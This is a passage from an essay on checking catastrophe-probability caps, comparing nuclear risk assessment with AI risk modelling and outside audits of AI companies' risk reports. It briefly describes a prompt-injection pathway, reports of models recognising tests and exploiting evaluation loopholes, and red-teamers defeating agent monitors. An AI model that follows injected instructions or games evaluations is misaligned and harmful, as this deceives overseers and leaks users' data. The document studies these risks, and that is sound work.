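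Even if plants have different accident frequencies, a regulator can compare the total number of accidents predicted for a fleet with the number observed. The predicted total is the sum of each plant's frequency over the years it has run. American assessments gave an average core damage frequency of about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year in the mid-1990s and 5×10⁻⁵ more recently. At those rates, we would expect between 0.2 and 0.4 core damage accidents over the 3,840 reactor-years in Siu and colleagues' count. There was one, at Three Mile Island. The chance of at least one would have been between 17 and 32 per cent, so the American record does not contradict the assessments.

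But it does little to support them. If the true average had been 5×10⁻⁴, ten times the recent estimate, the chance of one accident or none would still have been 43 per cent. The world's recent record is just as uninformative. About 3,800 reactor-years passed between the end of 2012 and the end of 2021 without another core damage accident. If the accident rate had stayed at Rose and Sweeting's historical rate, the chance of that would have been 36 per cent.

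The reply also prevents anyone from using operating experience to confirm a PRA that finds a plant safe. If accidents at other plants are not evidence about this one, neither are those plants' accident-free years. That leaves only the plant's own history, and 40 years without an accident give an upper bound on the accident probability of about 7 per cent a year, some 700 times the benchmark. A major upgrade makes even those years less relevant.

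In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) doubt that a plant has a constant frequency of core damage, because climate change alters the storms it faces, earthquakes tend to trigger more earthquakes, and engineers keep finding and removing ways for it to fail. They also argue that the standard calculation tends to give figures that are too low, because it assumes that the state of a plant's safety systems doesn't affect when problems occur. They see no good way to establish how accurate an estimate is, since no real reactor suffers core damage more than once.

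Operating experience is a much better test of the estimates for a plant's parts. Pumps or valves of the same type are similar enough for their failure records to be pooled, and they fail often enough to provide useful data. Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies of operating data broadly agreed with the component failure rates in earlier PRAs. For whole safety systems, the estimates agreed reasonably well with the data for four of the five types compared, and there were too few data to judge the fifth. Some of the experts' early guesses about how often accidents would begin were too high.

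The numbers that contribute most to a final risk estimate are often the ones with the least data. In the earlier example of a plant with two backup generators, each generator failed with probability 0.03. By the 3/n rule, an operator could confirm that figure with about 100 successful starts. The probability that one shared cause disables both generators was 0.003. Confirming that would take about 1,000 occasions when the plant called on both generators and at least one worked.

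### The Lewis review

When the accident record can't show whether a risk estimate is right, a regulator has to rely on people who examine the model. The first reactor PRA, the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was examined unusually thoroughly. After a congressman complained about its summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and some had not been involved.

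A year later, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method of event trees and fault trees sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. The reviewers could not say whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because it contained opposing errors that they had no way to weigh against each other. The analysts had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate, and had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which lowered it. The reviewers were certain that the stated range of uncertainty was too narrow, but they couldn't say by how much.

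They also rejected the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They wrote that no analyst can make an event tree mathematically complete, so any result is open to revision when someone thinks of another way for the plant to fail.

The reviewers thought that only deep and systematic peer review could justify confidence in so large a calculation, and that this study had not received it. The NRC had collected more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, but the calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them, and the study team had evaded some valid criticisms. The reviewers also described a "siege mentality" among some NRC staff, who kept defending a control rod calculation that the reviewers considered indefensible.

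Other experts disagreed about the direction of the error. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the contractor Science Applications, Inc. compared the review with earlier ones by the power industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and its range of uncertainty 13 times too narrow. Dividing the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year by 12 gives one in 240,000. At that rate, the United States would have had a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one such accident in the 3,840 reactor-years that include Three Mile Island.

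Hendrie (1979), then chairman of the NRC, sent Congress the Commission's response in January. The Commission accepted the findings and said it did not consider the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA, mainly to compare designs and rank possible accidents. Staff who quoted the study's overall results had to mention that it was difficult to place high confidence in "estimates that are well below the values set by experience".

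One reviewer, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, had made the same point in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt is far below the limit set by experience. This is a serious problem for a probability cap, because any cap low enough to be worth having is well below that limit.

Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, Three Mile Island's second reactor melted down. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says the accident restored the study's reputation because its analysts had foreseen the danger of small coolant leaks and operator error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave those dangers too little priority. The study had therefore been a useful guide to what might go wrong, even though nobody could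 confirm its estimate of the total risk. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but impossible to measure.

### Standards, second models and benchmark exercises

Regulators and engineers have since made such reviews routine. American engineering societies publish a standard for PRAs, and reviewers examine a model before and during its use. The NRC also keeps its own PRA models of every commercial reactor operating in the United States, so its staff don't have to rely only on an operator's calculation. Siu and colleagues add that a well-documented model lets a reviewer trace each input to the result and try other assumptions.

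Checks on nuclear risk estimates are incomplete. The American standard requires analysts to describe their uncertainties but not to quantify them. Published ranges usually reflect doubt about inputs such as failure rates, not about whether the model has the right structure. Even so, in most of the full assessments from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues examined, the 95th percentile was about ten or more times the 5th. Most of the NRC's own models cover only events that start inside a plant at full power, and few include fires or earthquakes. An operator's model and the NRC's may agree partly because both use the same methods and industry data.

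A more direct check is to give several teams the same problem. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran four such benchmark exercises, covering the reliability of safety systems, failures with a common cause, human error, and whole accident sequences. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews them. In the second exercise, *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams studied the backup system that supplies cooling water at Grohnde, a German reactor. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise* (Poucet, 1988).

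Teams can easily reach different answers on such problems. In the generator example, if one team attributes 1 per cent of failures to shared causes and another 10 per cent, both figures might be defensible, but the second team's estimate of accident frequency would be three times the first's. The Ispra organisers hoped that the exercises would eventually lead to agreed procedures. Such procedures would make plants easier to compare, but teams that follow the same procedure can make the same mistake.

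In an international study of human error described by the NRC, teams used different methods to predict how control-room crews would handle a set of emergencies. Real crews then faced the emergencies in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and independent experts compared the results with each team's predictions. This comparison can expose a method that misjudges which tasks are hard. It is less useful for checking small probabilities, because even if 20 crews all succeeded, the upper bound on the chance of failure would be about 14 per cent. The crews also knew they were in a simulator.

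### Japanese and American estimates

A recent comparison shows how much accepted practices can differ. Since Fukushima, Japan has required operators to carry out and publish a PRA every five years. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for 11 Japanese reactors with estimates for 26 American ones. All were pressurised water reactors of the same generation, with broadly similar approaches to safety. To make the figures comparable, the researchers counted only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running at full power, and excluded internal flooding where they could identify its contribution.

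The Japanese core damage frequencies averaged 2.5×10⁻⁶ and the American ones 2.4×10⁻⁵, about ten times higher. Two of the Japanese reactors, which started up in the 1980s, had lower figures than one of the new American designs in the comparison. The exact gap is a little uncertain, because the American values that the paper lists plant by plant average about 1.8×10⁻⁵, which would make the gap about sevenfold. The lowest of those values is below the Japanese average.

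The researchers searched the published reports for reasons why the Japanese risk estimates are lower than the American ones. Japanese data give lower failure rates for several important components, including emergency diesel generators and some pumps, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Loss of electrical power contributes heavily to the risk at many American plants, but even if that contribution were removed, several would still have much higher totals than the Japanese plants. Japanese operators have added safety equipment since Fukushima, but in an earlier assessment the largest addition only halved the estimated core damage frequency. Some American plants already have the automatic valves and extra relief valves that help to explain differences among the Japanese plants. The American assessments are mostly older, but newer assessments show no clear tendency to give lower figures.

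Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low figures reflect data, assumptions and modelling choices as well as equipment, and should not be read as direct measures of safety. They did not recalculate any plant's risk with the other country's data, so they can't say how much each cause contributes. They also could not compare how the two countries model human error or failures with a shared cause. Some of the gap could therefore be a real difference in safety. But they note that many of the Japanese plants now report higher frequencies than they did in 2004, while American figures have tended to fall since the 1990s. They take this as a sign that earlier Japanese assessments rested on choices that were hard to defend, and cite George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner who has described a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan.

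If both countries adopted a cap of 10⁻⁵ for this kind of accident, all 11 Japanese reactors would comply, but 15 of the 26 American ones would not. If the whole gap between the two countries' estimates came from modelling, and Japanese analysts adopted American practice, their figures would rise about tenfold and only two of the 11 reactors would still comply, even though nothing at the plants had changed. An auditor who checked each assessment against its own country's guidance could approve all 37 without finding an error, although their figures fall on both sides of the cap.

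A cap between the two averages would also reward operators for choosing the more favourable data. Narukawa and colleagues warn that a low figure can become a formal justification for leaving a plant as it is. A regulator could prevent some of this by prescribing the same data and methods for everyone. The comparison would be fairer, but the cap would then apply to the output of an official formula, and any error in it would affect every plant at once.

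Regulators could also require operators to repeat the calculation with other defensible inputs. If the results ranged from 2.5×10⁻⁶ to 2.4×10⁻⁵, the operator would not have shown compliance with a cap of 10⁻⁵. Whether the plant could run would then depend on who bore the burden of proof. A cap of 10⁻⁴ avoids this problem, since the highest figure in the comparison is 5.6×10⁻⁵. However, these figures leave out fires, floods and earthquakes, which can add a good deal to the risk.

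### What a nuclear audit certifies

An auditor can certify that analysts used a sound method, that their component data match experience, and that other specialists have looked for omissions. The auditor can also confirm that the operator dealt with the weaknesses they found. For example, the Reactor Safety Study identified a valve problem as the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one type of reactor, and by the time Lewis and colleagues reported, operators had addressed it at the plants affected. Comparisons within one model are more reliable than its estimate of total risk. When an operator compares the risk with and without a third generator, many of the model's errors affect both estimates equally and largely cancel out.

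None of this establishes that the true core damage frequency is below the stated number. A law requiring a competent, independently reviewed assessment would be enforceable and would probably make plants safer. But regulators could not verify compliance with a law requiring the true frequency to be below 10⁻⁵. Neither a review nor the accident record can establish that, even after thousands of reactor-years of operation, and there is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe.

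## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so an assessor has to build a probability from smaller estimates or ask people to estimate it directly. AI companies' tests provide some of the data, but they mostly measure capabilities, such as how many hacking problems a model can solve. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat these scores as inputs to a risk estimate. A high score does not show who would use the ability, against whom, or how much harm would follow.

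### Adapting PRA to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of an AI system's characteristics, much as a nuclear analyst starts from a plant's pipes, pumps and power supplies. The four main headings are the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could damage. These divide into narrower entries, down to individual hazards. The most detailed entries are only examples, so assessors have to add hazards that fit the system they are assessing.

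Assessors imagine each characteristic on the list at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged. They look for harm from dangerous abilities and from useful tasks done badly. More thorough versions of the method also examine pairs of characteristics because, for example, expertise in hacking may matter much more when a system has privileged access to a network.

The assessor then describes a pathway from each hazard to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system answers questions from a store of outside documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The system later retrieves it during a routine query, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to someone who should not have it. The assessor estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

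P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Wisakanto and colleagues consider precise probabilities misleading for events without precedent, so they have assessors choose a probability band instead. Each ordinary band covers a factor of ten, and the lowest runs from one in 100 million to one in ten million. The probabilities apply to a period that the assessor sets, such as one year or five. Six other bands describe severity, from at least one death to at least 500 million. A table gives the risk level, from 0 to 9, for each combination of probability and severity.

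The bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they are too coarse for checking a cap. In the worst severity band, level 8 covers every probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100, so two systems can share a level even if one is almost a hundred times riskier. The scale also has no band between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, which is where Russell's proposed limits of one in 100 million to one in a billion a year fall.

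The method also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas a nuclear PRA adds up their frequencies. Taking the highest level stops minor scenarios from diluting a serious one, but it can understate the total risk. Suppose 50 separate pathways to a global catastrophe each have a probability of 5×10⁻⁵ a year. The total is about 2.5×10⁻³ a year, which belongs in level 8, but the report card would show level 7, the same level as for a single pathway.

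Some inputs come from measurements. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, an assessor can use that figure as evidence for one step, but still has to judge how closely the test resembled real misuse. For steps in which harm spreads through society, such as the effect of a failed power grid on hospitals, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mostly on structured judgement. They acknowledge that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. The tool was an early test version when the paper was published, and Wisakanto and colleagues left it to later studies to examine how consistently different assessors would use it.

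### From test scores to expected harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) examines fewer scenarios in more detail. For each kind of attack, it multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Its example categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine such combinations.

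Analysts first estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents and case studies. They then ask experts how AI would change it. Each question refers to a task from a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. For example, if this is the hardest coding task a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to develop a certain kind of malware? The experts' answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve that links test scores to probabilities. When a company releases a new model, analysts can look up its score on the curve without assembling another panel. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this method with a set of hacking problems.

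This is a form of expert elicitation in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a range for the annual damage.

| Input | What data can show | What experts have to judge |
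|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Past activity, from threat reports | How many more people AI would enable or tempt |
| Attempts per attacker | Past activity | How much faster attackers would work with AI |
| Chance of success | Past attacks and the model's test scores | What a test score means for a real attack |
| Damage per success | Recorded losses | Whether AI would let attackers hit larger targets |

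In the cyber report, AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the others, the analysts used AI models instructed to answer as experts. The human answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed one. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable systems, the ones a cap is mainly meant to control. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

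The AI stand-ins predicted a lower total risk than the human experts and gave narrower ranges. Their estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also warns of circularity when AI models estimate the danger of similar AI models.

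The methodology paper includes a small test of its human reviewers. The analysts changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a cyber security expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, working in the field with the best data, and it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

The method is also harder to apply to catastrophes than to ordinary cybercrime. There is no pre-AI baseline for an AI system escaping human control. Murray and colleagues add that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome and probably understate the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling those events separately, but those are the events a probability cap is meant to limit.

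### What a laboratory trial can settle

Experiments can replace some of the judgement. An estimate of the risk of biological attacks depends partly on how much AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

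*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) measured part of this input in a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about practical work than a score on written questions, and a reason to lower the estimate for that step.

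But a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose that half the novices had AI help and that one in ten would finish the tasks without it. If AI doubled that success rate, the trial would have only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, AI would have to raise the rate to about 27 per cent. Such a trial therefore could not justify entering "no effect" into a risk model.

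The result is also limited to novices and to models that companies have since replaced with more capable ones. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, and none about how many people would attempt an attack or how far a pathogen would spread. An assessor who uses the trial has data for one step but still relies on judgement for most of the others.

### Asking for the number directly

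Forecasters can state a probability without working through scenarios. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged.

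Spread evenly over the 78 years, the specialists' median is about 4×10⁻⁴ a year and the superforecasters' about 5×10⁻⁵. A cap of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) a year on the total risk from AI would lie between them, so the activity would be forbidden on the specialists' median and permitted on the superforecasters'. Under a cap at Russell's level, it would be forbidden on either median, because even the lower one is about 5,000 times his looser limit.

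Members of the same profession disagree at least as much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

The method of combining forecasts can change the result as much as the choice of forecasters. Tegmark's 90 per cent and Ball's 0.01 per cent differ by a factor of 9,000, although the two men were not answering quite the same question. Their ordinary average is 45 per cent, but their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is just under 1 per cent. A law that relied on forecasts would have to specify both whom to ask and how to average their answers.

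Forecasters may have data in mind, but an outsider who sees only a percentage can't tell which data they used or how heavily they weighted them, and so can't separate the measured inputs from the judgement. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use the result. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how far general forecasting skill extends to technical questions, such as how much an AI ability helps with one step of a cyber attack.

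### How errors combine

A scenario model at least shows its parts, so an assessor can work out how errors in them affect the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups a year try to start a pandemic with help from AI. Each has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining a workable design. A group with a design has a 2 per cent chance of producing and releasing the pathogen, and a release has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The annual probability is approximately

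2 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴.

Suppose also that each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the typical size of the four errors combined is √4 = 2 times the size of one, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9. If all the errors point the same way, the factor is 3⁴ = 81.

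The last column of the table assumes that the factor of three marks a 90 per cent range and that the uncertainty is lognormal, as in the earlier nuclear example.

| Errors in the four factors | Range for the annual probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1×10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁴ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ |
| Fully aligned | 1×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻³ | 3.5×10⁻³ |

The central estimate is 10⁻⁴ in both rows. Under a cap of one in 1,000 on the mean, the activity would comply if the errors were independent but would exceed the cap by a factor of 3.5 if they were aligned. An assessor cannot tell which case applies from the four numbers alone.

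Errors in assessing AI are probably correlated to some extent. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so one that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it. An assessor who underestimates the model at one step will therefore tend to underestimate it at the next. They find that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

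Murray and colleagues partly address the problem by taking all the inputs for each simulated result from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are not mixed with an optimist's low ones. This does not help if the whole panel has made the same mistake. Their simulation also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. If AI tripled the chance of success and the number of attackers tripled in response, the risk would rise ninefold.

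Analysts can model these links with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which factors influence which others. But a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be connected, and a yes-or-no factor that depends on ten others can need 1,024 probabilities, most of which experts would have to supply. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra detail can make an estimate look more accurate than it is.

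### When the argument itself is wrong

All these ranges assume that the model has the right structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the chance that it does not. They split the probability of a catastrophe into the case where the safety argument is sound and the case where it is flawed. Suppose that an argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁶, that it has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, and that the risk in that case is 10⁻³. The total is

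0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1×10⁻⁵.

The total is 11 times the stated risk, and more than 90 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A developer could not reduce the total much by calculating a lower risk from the same argument, because it would still be 10⁻⁵ even if the argument implied no risk.

A very low cap therefore requires very high confidence in the reasoning. If the risk when the argument fails is the same 10⁻³, a developer could meet Russell's looser limit of 10⁻⁸ only if the chance of a serious flaw in the argument were below one in 100,000.

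The 1 per cent and the 10⁻³ are judgements too, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about them. Someone who thinks the risk would be only 10⁻⁷ if the argument failed would get a total of almost exactly 10⁻⁶ and see little reason to worry about flaws in the argument. A detailed calculation does not settle the dispute between direct forecasters, because each side can put its original opinion into the second term. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that better modelling alone could show compliance with a very low cap.

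### What reactors have and AI systems lack

Nuclear analysts can at least check their failure rates for pumps and valves, but AI developers have no equivalent rates. They produce a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, and Wisakanto and colleagues note that nobody can easily divide the result into components with known failure rates. The absence of past catastrophes only loosely limits the probability of one. By the 3/n rule, 30 years without a catastrophic biological attack would put the annual probability below about 10 per cent, and most of those years came before capable AI.

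A reactor can also run for decades with the same basic design, while AI companies replace their models within months. Murray and colleagues report that experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete the estimates for one scenario. Their curve, which converts benchmark scores to probabilities, is meant to avoid repeating that work for each new model. But once models solve every task in a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish between them, and analysts have to find harder tasks and consult the experts again. Participants in the workshop wanted analysts to revise an estimate whenever new evidence undermined one of its assumptions, but they doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

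People respond to AI systems in ways that change the risk. Attackers switch tactics when a defence works, and defenders repair the weaknesses that attackers use, so a model of one typical attack may be out of date before the end of the year it covers. AI systems can also respond to the assessment itself, whereas a valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. When an AI model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the assessor has to consider whether the model lacks the ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or the model recognised the test.

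Even for a nuclear reactor, no list of possible accidents is complete, but a reactor does one job, and physics limits what can happen in its core. A general-purpose AI system can take on tasks its developer never considered and find new ways of doing them. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

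The calculations do not correct for missing scenarios. Analysts can add a term for pathways that nobody has modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Workshop participants concluded that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. For example, if nine scenarios have a combined probability of 10⁻⁵ and account for a third of the real risk, the total is 3×10⁻⁵, but nobody knows the actual fraction. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a cap, but not that it complies.

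### What the estimates are good for

Modellers defend explicit numbers, even uncertain ones, because experts can then see where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one expects ten attackers a year and the other a thousand. Analysts can also find out which input contributes most to the uncertainty and fund an experiment like the novice trial to measure it.

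Estimates of frequent harms such as fraud can also be checked against recorded damage. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cybercrime tenfold and the recorded damage does not change, its makers have reason to revise it. This check is little help with extinction, and even for cybercrime, Jackson and colleagues describe large differences between sources of damage data. They add that a baseline without AI will be harder to establish as more attackers use AI.

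Modellers also argue that they can use their estimates to rank safeguards even if the total is wrong, as with comparisons within a nuclear PRA. In the pandemic example, cutting the chance of producing and releasing the pathogen by three quarters reduces the risk more than halving the chance of obtaining a design, whatever the original total. Jackson and colleagues see agreement between two models on such rankings as a good sign, even when their estimates of annual damage are very different.

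The ranking is less reliable when safeguards act on different pathways. Suppose one safeguard halves a risk of 10⁻⁴ and another eliminates a separate risk of 3×10⁻⁵. The first prevents more harm, but if the larger risk was overestimated by a factor of three, the second prevents more. A regulator can still use such a comparison to decide where more evidence is needed. But compliance with a cap depends on the total risk, and two models that rank the same safeguard first may give totals on opposite sides of the limit.

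Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the results differ, analysts can trace the difference to particular assumptions. If the results agree, analysts can have more confidence in them, though less so if every model uses the same experts and test scores. Jackson and colleagues also propose testing parts of a model separately, for example by comparing its prediction for one step with the result of a trial. Nobody has yet established how many such checks would justify relying on the model's overall estimate.

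Research may solve some of these problems, but others need a decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes cases where scientists lack a consensus, where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and where people agree on a method but apply it poorly. More trials could narrow the range of estimates for how much AI helps a novice. Legislators would still have to decide how much unmodelled risk to assume and whose judgement to accept, and those choices can move an estimate above or below a cap without new evidence about the AI system.

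## What an outside auditor of AI risk estimates can check

Before a regulator can compare a company's risk estimate with a cap, someone outside the company has to check how the estimate was made. The closest thing to such an audit today is the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Since October 2025, it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Auditing a risk estimate involves six jobs, some much harder than others.

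| Job | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Compares the company's statements with its internal records | Yes, with access |
| Tests | Repeats a sample of tests and tries to defeat safeguards | Mostly, though a model may recognise a test |
| Pathways | Looks for routes to catastrophe that the company left out | Partly: can find omissions but not rule them out |
| Experts | Checks whom the company asked, and how | Yes, but the answers may still be wrong |
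| Assumptions | Recalculates with other defensible inputs | Yes, if the company hands over its model |
| Second estimate | Has another team start from the same evidence | Only with access for both teams |

### Facts and tests

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring",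 according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The public statement matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it, which nobody could have discovered without the private version.

A company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, reports that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who regularly sent test requests through the filters might have found the gap much sooner.

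By the 3/n rule, an auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence that a filter misses fewer than one request in 1,000 needs to test about 3,000 requests without a miss. A computer can run that many trials quickly, whereas a reactor fleet would need years to provide as many trials of anything. But the result applies only to requests like the ones in the sample, and a skilled attacker will look for others. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

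Even a well-run test may be uninformative. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's latest models had become too capable for its best tests of automated research, so the company was less confident than before in keeping its rating for that risk at "low".

### Missing pathways and expert opinion

METR has already found one important omission. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risks of automating AI research and development (R&D), and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. By November, METR thought such acceleration was happening, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although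 AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

Finding one omission doesn't reveal how many remain, but an auditor could borrow a method from ecology. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by making two catches and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose that a company lists 20 pathways to catastrophe, an independent team lists 15, and ten are on both lists. The team has found half of the company's pathways, so its 15 may be about half of the total:

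20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 25 pathways, which suggests that there are about five more that neither team found. This estimate is probably too low if the teams think alike, because they will list the same obvious pathways and miss the same obscure ones. It also doesn't show how probable the missing pathways are, and one of them could account for most of the risk.

METR's May review also criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of its models, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. An auditor can identify these problems without knowing the right answers. If a panel estimated the probability of catastrophe, the auditor could also check who declined to take part, who held shares in the company, and whether the company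 had fixed the method of combining answers before seeing them.

### Changing the assumptions

Whether Anthropic has passed its threshold of two depends heavily on how analysts interpret the evidence. In informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them work about 12 times as fast, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sketches a way to relate such figures to overall progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more training computation and better algorithms. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computation for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, making labour 12 times more productive improves algorithms √12 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. Suppose also that algorithms accounted for half of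 earlier progress and that training computation keeps growing as before. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1 + 3.5) / 2 ≈ 2.2.

But if labour has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, algorithms improve only 12^0.3 ≈ 2.1 times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. The same survey answer can therefore put the company above or below the threshold, depending on the weight given to labour. Cotra starts from a doubling of progress and estimates that it would require very roughly a tenfold increase in labour, close to what the staff reported.

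METR's main measurement avoids surveys. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The results still vary widely:

| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
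| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and that it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. All this uncertainty is about something that had already happened, in a company that had shared its scores, and an auditor of the probability of extinction would have far less to work with.

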